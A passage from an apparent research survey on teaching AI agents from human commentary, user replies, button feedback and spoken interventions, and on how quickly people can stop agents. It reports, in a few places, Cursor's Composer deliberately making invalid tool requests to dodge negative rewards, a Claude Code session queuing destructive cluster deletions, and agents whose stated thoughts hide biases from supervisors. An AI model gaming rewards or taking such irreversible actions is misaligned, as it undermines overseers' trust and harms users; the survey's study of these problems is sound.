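The thoughts came every 3.2 seconds on average, about six times as often as the minimum for Game-TARS's players. Each was around 37 tokens long, about two short sentences, so nobody could have spoken them all while playing. The annotators knew what the player did next, so a thought placed before an action can still be an after-the-fact justification of it.

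The researchers divided the mission into five tasks and tested each version of Lumine three times per task. The version without the final training stage succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, and the version with it succeeded in 14. Among versions that received the current picture without recent history, successes rose from 1 to 8 with the final stage.

Without the final stage, the agent often stopped to fight enemies or attempt puzzles and then lost track of the mission. With it, the agent could replace its original instruction with a goal that fitted the current situation. It completed the mission in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 for people new to the game and 53 for experts. It also completed the next two acts, which the written thoughts didn't cover, in 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for experts.

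These results are encouraging, but some of the improvement may have come from extra training. In the final stage, Lumine trained on another 15 hours of recordings of the same mission the researchers used in the test. Unlike the earlier recordings, these still included the moments when players were waiting, which could teach the agent when to wait. Training on the same 15 hours without the thoughts would show how much the thoughts added.

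Reconstruction may have worked better for Lumine than for UI-TARS-2 because the game makes players' goals easier to infer. It lists the current mission and marks the destination on screen, so an experienced player can often tell why someone is running in a certain direction. In ordinary computer use, the reason for an action may never appear on the screen, as when someone avoids booking the 9:10 train because a friend warned them about it.

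The written thoughts also had gaps. Lumine rarely used fast travel and didn't try to restore its characters' health. The researchers attribute this partly to the thoughts, which covered only the first hour of the game and included neither habit. Annotators who describe a skilled player's successful opening may leave out what an agent needs when things go badly later.

### What people say when they don't know the rules

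People may say more about uncertainty and mistakes when they are learning something new. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The dataset has 144 recordings from 64 paid participants across 25 games, with 136,876 actions matched to live speech.

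Participants had to pass a ten-minute practice game before starting. They were then assigned up to three games, each limited to one hour. If someone was silent for about ten seconds, a message reminded them to keep talking. The instructions told them that detailed explanations mattered more than speed.

The researchers compared the recordings with 250 public records of AI agents playing the same games. The table uses 119 successful runs by agents that had a harness, which is extra software for tasks such as storing memories or testing ideas. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its labels marking when a player had understood a rule, and 97 were correct.

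| Behaviour | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Recordings with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking actions without a particular hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Wrong conclusions about a rule that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

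The clearest difference is that people described the rules less precisely than AI agents did. One participant said that an enemy was following their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy would be. In another game, an AI agent recorded that an object had moved down by six pixels. People were also more likely to try something just to find out what would happen. An agent trained on these recordings might learn to act on a rough idea, which is useful when it can't measure everything.

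Comparing how many wrong conclusions agents and people reach is harder, because AI agents put many precise claims into their notes and code, where mistakes are easy to find, but a person can act on a wrong idea without ever saying it. For about 22% of the rules in the levels participants reached, the researchers found no clear evidence that the participants had understood them, even though all of these participants completed their games. Thinking aloud therefore gives only a partial record of what someone knows.

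The AI agents in the comparison also differ in model, computing power and how much of their reasoning is accessible. The comparison describes these particular records and can't show whether a difference comes from the model, the harness or the way the agent reported its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues kept only completed games, so all the human recordings are successful. Because the collection leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, it can't be used to measure how often people succeed. It probably also overstates how well people correct their mistakes, since someone who never corrected an important one would be less likely to finish.

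The recordings still contain plenty of temporary failures. Participants failed to reach an intended goal or subgoal in 1,002 attempts, and later recovered in 916 of them. An agent could learn from these examples how to change a plan that isn't working. It would learn much less about how people get stuck for good, or when they should stop and ask for help. The researchers didn't train an agent on the recordings, so the usefulness of this data is still unknown.

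### Do the thoughts guide the actions?

An agent trained on spoken thoughts might use them to choose its actions, or it might only produce similar text. The training objective allows either. Suppose an agent booking a train gives the recorded thought, "the 9:10 goes to the wrong station", a probability of 0.2, and gives the correct click a probability of 0.5 regardless of the thought. The training penalty is the negative natural log of each probability, so it is 1.61 for the thought and 0.69 for the click, a total of 2.30. If training raises the probability of the thought to 0.4, the total falls to 1.61, although the agent is no more likely to choose the right train.

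Some evidence suggests that these agents' thoughts affect their actions. When Game-TARS generated a false thought that it had reached a goal, it sometimes stopped acting. In Lumine, each thought takes the place that a written instruction had in the previous stage of training. Before the final stage, a more detailed instruction for collecting an item floating in the air raised the success rate from 20% to 100%, so the agent had clearly learned to use words in that position.

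Lumine's only failed run in the mission test also suggests that its thoughts mattered. Lumine fell off a platform on the way to its destination, didn't generate a thought about using the game's guidance to find the way back, and wandered the city until time ran out.

However, the connection between thought and action was unreliable. Lumine generated 593 thoughts during the mission, and the researchers judged 8.8% of them to be wrong. These most often misread the character's condition or described something that wasn't there. Sometimes Lumine had a reasonable thought but didn't act on it. A wrong thought didn't always cause a failure, perhaps because the agent could still act sensibly from what was on the screen.

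Agents can also succeed without revealing much of their reasoning. In the ARC-AGI-3 records, GPT-6 Astra completed 12 games with a standard setup and all 25 with one that preserved more of its reasoning between steps. Yet the public records contained evidence that it understood 77.5% of the available rules with the standard setup and only 41.2% with the other. Liu and colleagues caution that missing evidence doesn't mean the model failed to understand a rule. A supervisor therefore can't reliably infer a poor plan from a short or vague explanation.

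The most direct test is to change a thought and leave everything else the same, as MIRI had hoped to do with its stories. *RoboThink* did something similar with feedback from outside the agent, and found that reversing the feedback made the trained robot move the other way. For the train-booking agent, a researcher could replace "the 9:10 goes to the wrong station" with "the 9:10 goes to the right station" and see whether the agent still clicks on the 9:40. If it always does, the thought has no effect on its choice.

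If the choice does change, the thought has some influence, but other things may too. The agent might avoid trains to the wrong station, as its thoughts suggest, and also favour whichever company appears first on the page without mentioning this in its thoughts. A supervisor who read only those thoughts would catch a mistake about the station but miss the bias.

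## What can be learned from the remarks of an agent's users?

Thinking aloud for a dataset is extra work that people are usually paid to do, but users already comment on the agents they use. A remark such as "no, the other file" shows that the agent opened the wrong file and hints at what it should have done, even if the user isn't trying to train it. If agents could learn from such remarks, developers could hire fewer annotators, and the training would cover the tasks that people actually give their agents.

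A chat message counts as live commentary while the conversation is ongoing. Users normally wait for the agent to finish its turn, so they have more time to comment than someone coaching a robot, and their message usually refers to the turn they have just read. But chat messages are harder to use as training data because they often mix a judgement with a new request, whereas a coach's "move to the left" can go straight into a robot's training data.

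### Approval while the agent acts

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) tested a simple form of user feedback in a game where a user and an agent collected sets of matching cards in a 3D world. The user typed instructions, watched the agent carry them out, and could press a button at any time to approve or disapprove. The feedback was live but contained no words, so the experiment is relevant to timing and training, but not to interpreting language.

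The system converts the user's button presses into a reward for each action. It counts an approval as +1 and a disapproval as −1, and subtracts 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for the user's reaction time. It then adds up the values of the presses between the start of one action and the start of the next. A positive total gives the action a reward of +1, and a negative total gives it −1. Suppose the agent starts turning left at 3.0 seconds and starts walking forward at 4.0 seconds. The system treats a disapproval at 4.1 seconds as if it came at 3.9, so it counts against the turn.

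Only about 63% of actions received a reward in this way, so when an action had none, the researchers used the reward of a later action, up to eight steps ahead. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82% without increasing the proportion of wrong rewards, which was about 7% in a sample they checked by hand.

The agent learned from these rewards as a contextual bandit, which means that it tried to maximize the immediate reward and ignored any rewards that came later. This is less short-sighted than it sounds, because a user who disapproves of a left turn has often already thought about where it leads. For each action a, given instruction x and observation o, training changes the policy π in the direction

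c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o)

where r is the reward and ∇ log π(a | x, o) is the change to the network that makes the action more likely. A reward of −1 reverses the direction. The factor c is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent chose it, up to a maximum of 1. If a turn had a probability of 0.5 when the user disapproved of it, and training has since reduced this to 0.1, c is 0.2 and the old complaint has only a fifth of its original force. Without this factor, complaints about actions that the agent has almost stopped taking could cause huge, unstable changes.

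The researchers alternated between letting people use the agent and retraining it. Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, a gain of 15.4 points. Some of this gain came because users learned to give instructions that suited the agent. To measure that effect, the researchers randomly assigned users to the first or the last agent without telling them which they had. In this test, the first agent scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so training accounted for about 13 points of the gain.

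In a shorter experiment, an agent trained on feedback did about as well as one that received new human demonstrations from the same number of games, though it used less than half as many demonstrations in total. The comparison lasted only three rounds because the demonstrations ran out. Disapproval was important, as an agent trained without it scored 76.8% by the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the agent that used both kinds of feedback.

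Unlike ordinary customers, these users were paid crowdworkers who had passed a quiz. They earned points together with the agent and knew their feedback would train it. The 11 rounds cost nearly $16,000. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from people who have good reasons to give feedback, but most users of a commercial agent have weaker reasons to do so.

### A reply as a verdict and a hint

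*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from buttons to users' ordinary replies. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can work with files and other tools on its user's computer. OpenClaw-RL trains the model behind the assistant while people keep using it.

After each turn, a separate judge model receives the assistant's output and the user's next message, and gives a verdict of +1, −1 or 0. Under its instructions, thanks count as positive and a request to redo or change something counts as negative. If the judge finds that the message contains information that could have improved the assistant's turn, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences.

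Suppose a user asks how much money is left in a budget, and the assistant states a figure without opening the budget file. The user replies, "you should have checked the file first". The judge gives a verdict of −1 and writes a hint such as "Open the budget file before giving a figure."

The verdict makes every token of the assistant's answer less likely. To use the hint, the system adds it to the original request and recalculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each token. The training signal for a token is

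A = clip(ln(p_hint / p), −1, 1) · w

Here p is the token's original probability and p_hint is its probability with the hint. The clip keeps the logarithm between −1 and 1, so that one hint can't change the model too much. The weight w is the token's share of the total probability of the four tokens that were originally most likely.

Suppose the model can begin its answer only by stating a figure, with a probability of 0.8, or by opening the file, with a probability of 0.2. The hint changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. For stating a figure, the signal is ln(0.4/0.8) · 0.8, or about −0.55. For opening the file, ln(0.6/0.2) is about 1.1, which the clip reduces to 1, so the signal is 1 · 0.2, or 0.2. Training makes the model less likely to state a figure and more likely to open the file when someone later asks a similar question without the hint.

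Wang and colleagues tested the method with a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used OpenClaw for homework. The student wanted answers without bold text or numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments. None stated their preferences in the first message. The table gives the average number of sessions before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

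| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints helped when combined with verdicts but worked slowly on their own, probably because many replies contain nothing to make a hint from. The quality of the hints also mattered. The system chooses among up to three hints, favoring the one that best matches what the model was already likely to write. In a test with a larger model, this method took about 12.5 sessions, while choosing at random took 16.1, slightly worse than using no hints.

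For a model with a single user, training was no faster than the memory tools, which store information about the user and add it to later requests. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model. That may be because their tasks were closely related, so what one user taught the model could help the others.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated all three users. The other experiments, in which agents used command lines, screens, code and software tools, had no users. The results therefore show that the training works with clear and consistent replies, but not how well it works with people. The preferences were also easy to satisfy. The teaching assistant, for example, considered grading too brief if it was under 100 tokens, so a padded answer could pass.

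### Follow-ups in real conversations

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used messages from real people without a judge. Their method puts the user's next message directly into the prompt and compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without that message. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

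In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.06. The training signal is then ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, for "YES" and ln(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, for the comma. Training keeps the "YES" and discourages the rest, whereas a single verdict of −1 would penalize the whole answer.

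The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 recorded conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The users had talked to older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

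The gains came from the users' messages rather than the old answers. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. The main collection of conversations had been filtered for signs of feedback. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of unfiltered conversations instead produced smaller gains and slightly worse results in mathematics and coding.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on current users' responses. Cursor turns the responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. These improvements are small, but they come from people doing their own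 work. Cursor doesn't explain how the wording of a message affects the reward, so the result supports learning from users' behaviour in general more than learning from their remarks.

### Tesla's voice notes

Tesla collects spoken remarks from drivers who use Full Self-Driving, a system that controls the car while the driver supervises and takes over when necessary. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026), since 2023 drivers have been able to record a voice note after taking over. The notes were optional, and the on-screen prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

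In late April 2026, a software update made the prompt stay until the driver chose a reason or recorded a note. The reasons were initially "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla soon replaced "Other" with "Navigation", which, as Teslarati reported, separated map-related problems from the rest.

Like the steering corrections in QuickLAP, a takeover doesn't show why the driver intervened. The driver may have seen a pedestrian in the road or just wanted to park closer to the door. Drivers can explain their reason better in a voice note than with four buttons. They record the note seconds after the system has stopped driving, so it is closer to a short critique than to live commentary.

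In its release notes, as reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6*, Tesla asks drivers to "Help Tesla improve Self-Driving by selecting an intervention reason". Electrek plausibly infers that the answers give Tesla cleaner training data, but Tesla doesn't say so in the release notes. Nor does it explain there whether it transcribes the voice notes, turns them into labels or rewards, or uses them only to help engineers find faults. Electrek's reporter noticed that some problems he had reported improved in later updates, but Tesla might have fixed them without his reports.

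Drivers complained that the prompt was distracting. It appears just after a takeover, when the driver most needs to watch the road, and the original design blocked other controls, including navigation and climate. Tesla then made the prompt smaller. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) quoted a tester who liked being able to answer later. Drivers still couldn't swipe the prompt away, however.

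The requirement to answer also affected the data. Several drivers told Electrek's reporter that they tapped a random reason to clear the screen. Others could double-tap the microphone button, which recorded an empty note. TeslaMagz reported that many owners chose "Preference" when they had no complaint, because the menu had no option for that. Tesla can easily discard an empty recording, but a random choice looks the same as a sincere one, so some of the extra labels produced by requiring an answer are worse than no label.

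### Which users comment?

Most chatbot users don't say whether an answer was good. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from a large collection of real conversations. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

If unhappy users are more likely to comment, a small group can appear to be the majority. Suppose 900 users like an assistant's long answers and 100 would prefer short ones. If 1% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied users comment, the developer receives 9 comments in favour of long answers and 30 against. Training on these comments would push the assistant towards short answers, which nine in ten users don't want. Surveying a random sample of users would reveal the mistake.

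There seems to be little direct evidence about which users comment on agents, but Peng and colleagues found that reward models did consistently better when trained on data from ten times as many users, with the size of the dataset held equal. A thousand remarks from a thousand people are therefore probably more useful than a thousand from a few enthusiasts, though people who choose to comment may still differ from other users.

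Some users also ask for the wrong thing when they complain, and they often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000. Without those corrections, one reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few misleading remarks can do great harm if they are nearly the only ones on a subject. Approval can also mislead, since a model that learns to seek it may start to flatter its users.

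### What do silence and thanks mean?

A user who doesn't reply may be satisfied, busy or annoyed enough to have left. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of their 20,000 conversations because they contained no follow-up. Their method learns nothing from a user who gives up after one bad answer, who may have had the strongest complaint.

Moving on to another request is ambiguous too. OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to count it as a sign of success, but allows a neutral verdict if the new request is unrelated. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method usually makes almost no change to the model when the user moves on. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the second message barely changes the probability the model assigns to the words of the email. The method therefore misses some real approval, but it also avoids rewarding a bad email that the user decided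 to rewrite without help.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a system misinterprets politeness. In a simulated online shop with simulated users, a small language model bought products and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge could see whether each purchase was right, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

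Kongsilp then used a judge that saw only the users' requests and reactions. In three of five runs, the model's score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of these runs, the judge had accepted one to three failed attempts because the user had thanked the model warmly before giving up. One user had asked for shoes, received nothing and replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The model trained on these failures and largely stopped buying things.

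An improved judge discarded reactions that were not clear verdicts on the result. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the model trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after a single polite failure. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp suggests that they had too few lessons. A strict judge keeps out bad examples but may leave the model very little to learn from.

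Even a judge that interprets every reaction correctly can't learn from them what the user doesn't know. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they might thank an agent for changing a booking that it hadn't changed. In about 80% of the attempts the system learned from, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. Detecting these failures requires checking the database.

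These models had only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less fragile. But polite users and hidden outcomes are a problem for models of any size.

Ignoring cases without feedback is also risky. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

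### Consent to recorded speech

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that anyone who trains on users' conversations needs to be open about it and get consent. Suhr and Artzi met this standard fairly easily, since their users knew that their instructions and feedback would train the agent. The standard is harder to meet in a car, because a driver who taps the microphone to clear a prompt may not be thinking about training data, and the recording may include passengers who were never asked for consent.

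Tesla North describes Tesla's voice notes as anonymous, but a recording without the driver's name could still identify the driver by voice or by details they mention, such as where they live or whom they are visiting. Training can also carry private details into the model. Wang and colleagues list this risk among the unsolved problems for assistants that learn from their users.

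## Does commentary come in time to teach an agent or stop it?

Unlike a chat user, someone watching a robot has to respond while it is still moving, so their comments tend to come after the behaviour they refer to. A late comment can still teach an agent if the system works out which action it refers to, but saying "stop" after a robot has dropped a cup can't prevent the accident.

### Spreading a remark over recent actions

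Credit assignment can be hard for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, since thousands of actions may come before a reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive observer makes credit assignment much easier. The observer has already thought about where an action will lead, so they can judge it within about a second, and the agent only has to divide the judgement among a few recent actions.

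Their method, TAMER, does this with a probability density f(x), which describes how likely people are to respond after a delay of x seconds. If an action began t₁ seconds before the feedback arrived and ended t₂ seconds before it, the action's share of the feedback is

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = t₂ to x = t₁

Each action's share is the probability that the feedback refers to that action, so the shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, because people can't respond that quickly.

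Suppose the robot with the tea chooses a new action every 0.25 seconds. It turns too sharply, and a "no" arrives 0.8 seconds after the turn began, when the robot has already started three more actions. If delays are equally likely anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the probability density f is 1/0.6 within that range and zero outside it.

| Action | Time before the "no" | Overlap with the 0.2–0.8 s range | Share of the blame |
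|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn (the mistake) | 0.80 to 0.55 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| Next action | 0.55 to 0.30 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| Action after that | 0.30 to 0.05 s | 0.10 s | 17% |
| Current action | 0.05 s to now | none | 0% |

TAMER then compares the feedback h with the sum of its predictions for these actions, each multiplied by its share. If "no" counts as −1 and every prediction starts at 0, the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted feedback for the sharp turn falls by 0.042, and so does the prediction for the blameless action after it. One "no" isn't enough to distinguish the two. But if the robot makes the same turn on other occasions and follows it with different actions, the turn will get a share of the blame every time, and the other actions only occasionally.

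This rough division worked well enough in Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one. Nineteen people trained it by pressing keys, and Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Over 20 attempts, the TAMER agents collected more total reward on average than two agents that learned from the task's own reward.

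Later researchers chose very different ranges. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) combined the method with a neural network and allowed for delays of up to four seconds. For the tea robot, this would spread each "no" over 16 actions and give the sharp turn a share of only 6.6%. A wide range is more likely to include the action a slow observer meant, but it also spreads the blame to more actions the observer didn't mean. The network still learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback, and often outscored the people who had trained it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice of density as unclear and largely unexplored.

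### Letting blame fade with time

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed rating of an action, but people's ratings also depend on what they expect. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated its first step 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had already been taking that route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

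The researchers concluded that feedback compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore doesn't try to predict ratings. It uses praise to make recent actions more likely and criticism to make them less likely. To decide which actions to adjust, it keeps an eligibility trace, a running record in which older actions gradually fade. At each step it makes two updates:

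e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α · h · e

The first line updates the trace e, where s and a are the situation and action from d steps ago. As before, ∇ log π(a | s) is the change that makes that action more likely. The number λ is below 1 and shrinks the older entries. The second line changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by the feedback h times the trace, and α controls the size of the change. The delay d allows for human reaction time by keeping the newest actions out of the trace.

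Suppose d is 1 and λ is 0.5 for the tea robot. When the "no" arrives, the action that began 0.30 seconds earlier has a weight of 1, the one before it has 0.5, and the sharp turn has 0.25. Setting d to 3 would give the turn a weight of 1 and leave out both later actions, but a faster "no" would leave out the turn too.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 0.033 seconds. They set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary praise and criticism, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also give a stronger reward with a λ of 0.9999, which halves the weight about every four minutes and so rewards a whole sequence of actions.

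COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills, partly because new feedback made it forget what it had learned. The trainer was one of the researchers and used a game controller, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work with an ordinary person's speech. A system that understood speech could choose the trace's length from the words, using a short one for "careless!" and a long one for "that whole trip was lovely". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to neural networks by storing short windows of past behaviour and averaging the traces from many of them.

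### Long sentences and early warnings

These methods work best with button presses, which take almost no time. A sentence such as "No, that was much too close to the chair" might take 2.5 seconds to say. If the observer starts speaking 0.8 seconds after the sharp turn began, and the system records the remark when the sentence ends, the remark is recorded 3.3 seconds after the turn began. With a delay range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, TAMER applies the criticism to whatever the robot was doing 2.5 to 3.1 seconds after the turn began, which may have been backing away from the chair, and none of it to the turn. COACH's trace reaches further back, but it still weights those later actions more heavily than the turn.

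Speech recognition software can timestamp the start of each word, so the system could use the start of the sentence instead. That would fix this example, but the right moment depends on what the words mean. In "OK, it's going round the chair now, and that's too fast", the judgement comes at the end and refers to something that happened after the speaker began.

Some speakers also comment before an event happens. When Knierim and colleagues replayed the recordings of their Atari player, they found that the player said "yes" and "no" both in reaction to recent events and in anticipation of coming ones, so they included the half-second before and after each word.

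TAMER cannot apply feedback to an action that has not started yet, because it gives such actions a weight of zero. Suppose the observer guesses that the robot is about to turn and says "no" 0.3 seconds before it does. TAMER applies the "no" to what the robot was doing between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds before the turn. This is reasonable if the robot was approaching the chair too fast. But if only the turn was wrong, the robot learns to avoid a good approach and learns nothing about the turn.

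### Using the words to find the moment

The content of a remark can help show what it refers to. In *Learning to Sportscast* (2008), David Chen and Raymond Mooney trained a program to commentate on simulated robot football. People typed comments while they watched the games, and a separate program listed events such as passes and kicks. The researchers paired each comment with every event from the previous five seconds, which gave each comment two or three possible matches on average.

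Their program first learned from all the pairs, including the wrong ones. It then chose the most likely event for each comment, trained again on those choices, and repeated the process. If "passes to" appears near many different events but a pass is nearly always among them, the program can learn that the phrase describes a pass. This is good evidence that a system can learn from live commentary without anyone marking which event each comment describes. But the program learned to describe football rather than play it, and it relied on a ready-made list of events.

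Narrated videos are harder to align because speakers often talk about things that aren't on screen. In *HowTo100M* (2019), Antoine Miech and colleagues collected clips from over a million instructional videos and inspected 400 clips by hand. Only about half showed at least one object or action that the speaker mentioned at the time. A cook may say "add the onions" while still chopping them, or tell a story about their grandmother. The researchers later developed a method that let each clip match any of several neighbouring sentences, so training no longer assumed that the words spoken during a clip described it.

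A system that trains an agent could combine timing with meaning in the same way. In the tea example, the timing of the "no" split the blame 42%, 42% and 17% among the three actions. Suppose the observer had said "too close to the chair", and a model estimated that those words were nine times as likely to describe the sharp turn as either later action. Weighting the shares by these likelihoods and rescaling them raises the turn's share from 42% to about 87%. Game-TARS uses the same idea to match thoughts to later actions, although timing errors in its logs needed a separate correction based on the cursor.

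### How long does it take to stop an agent?

Before a spoken warning can stop an agent, the observer has to notice the problem, start to speak and finish the word, then the system has to recognise the word and the agent has to respond. The table gives estimated times for a spoken "no" and for a stop button.

| Stage | Saying "no" | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and reacting | 0.2–0.8 s | 0.2–0.8 s |
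| Finishing the word | 0.6–0.8 s | none |
| Recognising the word (assumed) | 0.3 s | none |
| Robot's next decision | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Total | 1.1–1.9 s | 0.2–0.8 s |

The reaction times are the typical delays that MacGlashan and colleagues give for human feedback, and the robot's decision time comes from their experiment. The word's duration comes from Knierim and colleagues' recordings of "yes" and "no". The speech recognition time is an assumption, and the actual time varies between systems.

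The total for speech is probably too low for most situations. People need time to choose a word as well as to notice a problem. OLAF learned from typed corrections, and its developers assumed that people needed a second or two to press a button. Saying a full sentence takes longer still. Having a language model interpret the words before the robot stops may add more seconds, so it makes sense to send "stop" straight to the robot's controls and interpret the rest of the sentence afterwards.

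At half a metre per second, the robot with the tea travels between half a metre and a metre before a spoken "no" takes effect. In the same time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 to 26 metres before its brakes even begin to slow it. Speech may be fast enough to stop a slow robot before it hits a chair across the room, but it is too slow for a car, so a driver needs the brake pedal.

Software agents can be slow to decide and then act almost instantly. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) introduces NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while a computer-use agent is thinking. In one example, the agent decided to click on a cyan square in a colour-matching game but took 5.8 seconds to issue the click. By then the squares had moved, so NightWatch discarded the click. In another, NightWatch cancelled the agent's reasoning because a new alarm had appeared.

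Those delays would give a person plenty of time to say "stop" if they could see what the agent was planning and the system could cancel a decision already in progress. If the agent shows only its finished actions, the person may not see a command to delete a folder until the folder is gone.

Users often want an interrupted agent to do something else, not just to stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) proposes a measure for agents that use websites called SR(k), which is the share of interrupted tasks in which the agent achieves the user's new goal within k actions of the interruption. An agent that stops quickly but can't work out how to reach the new goal would score badly.

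### Which actions can people undo?

A late warning matters less if someone can reverse the damage. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a saved file, and a robot can put down a carton it picked up by mistake. But RoboThink's reversing method couldn't clean up a spill, a programmer may lose unsaved work for good, and nobody can take back an email once a customer has read it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent would have a 55% chance of taking at least one in any 100 actions. In practice, they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. The 0.8% figure is approximate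 because Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the task.

A rare mistake can also be very large. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to end processes in about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors. An automated check caught the commands before they ran. A person who noticed the commands only as they took effect might have saved some of the work, but more could have been lost with each second of delay.

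### Can a person keep watching?

The time budget holds only if the observer is already looking at the right thing, which is hard to keep doing when problems are rare. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested how well people check a coding agent's commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Each session included one request for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

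The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. That could explain the low overall figure, but it doesn't explain the decline as easily, since the stakes stayed the same throughout the session.

People who train agents also give less feedback over time. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that trainers in several TAMER studies gave a lot of feedback early on and very little later, and suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons. Another explanation, from MacGlashan and colleagues, is that people see less need to praise an agent once it has learned to behave well. To check whether a silent observer is still watching, a system could occasionally show them a harmless mistake and record whether they respond.

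### How often do users interrupt?

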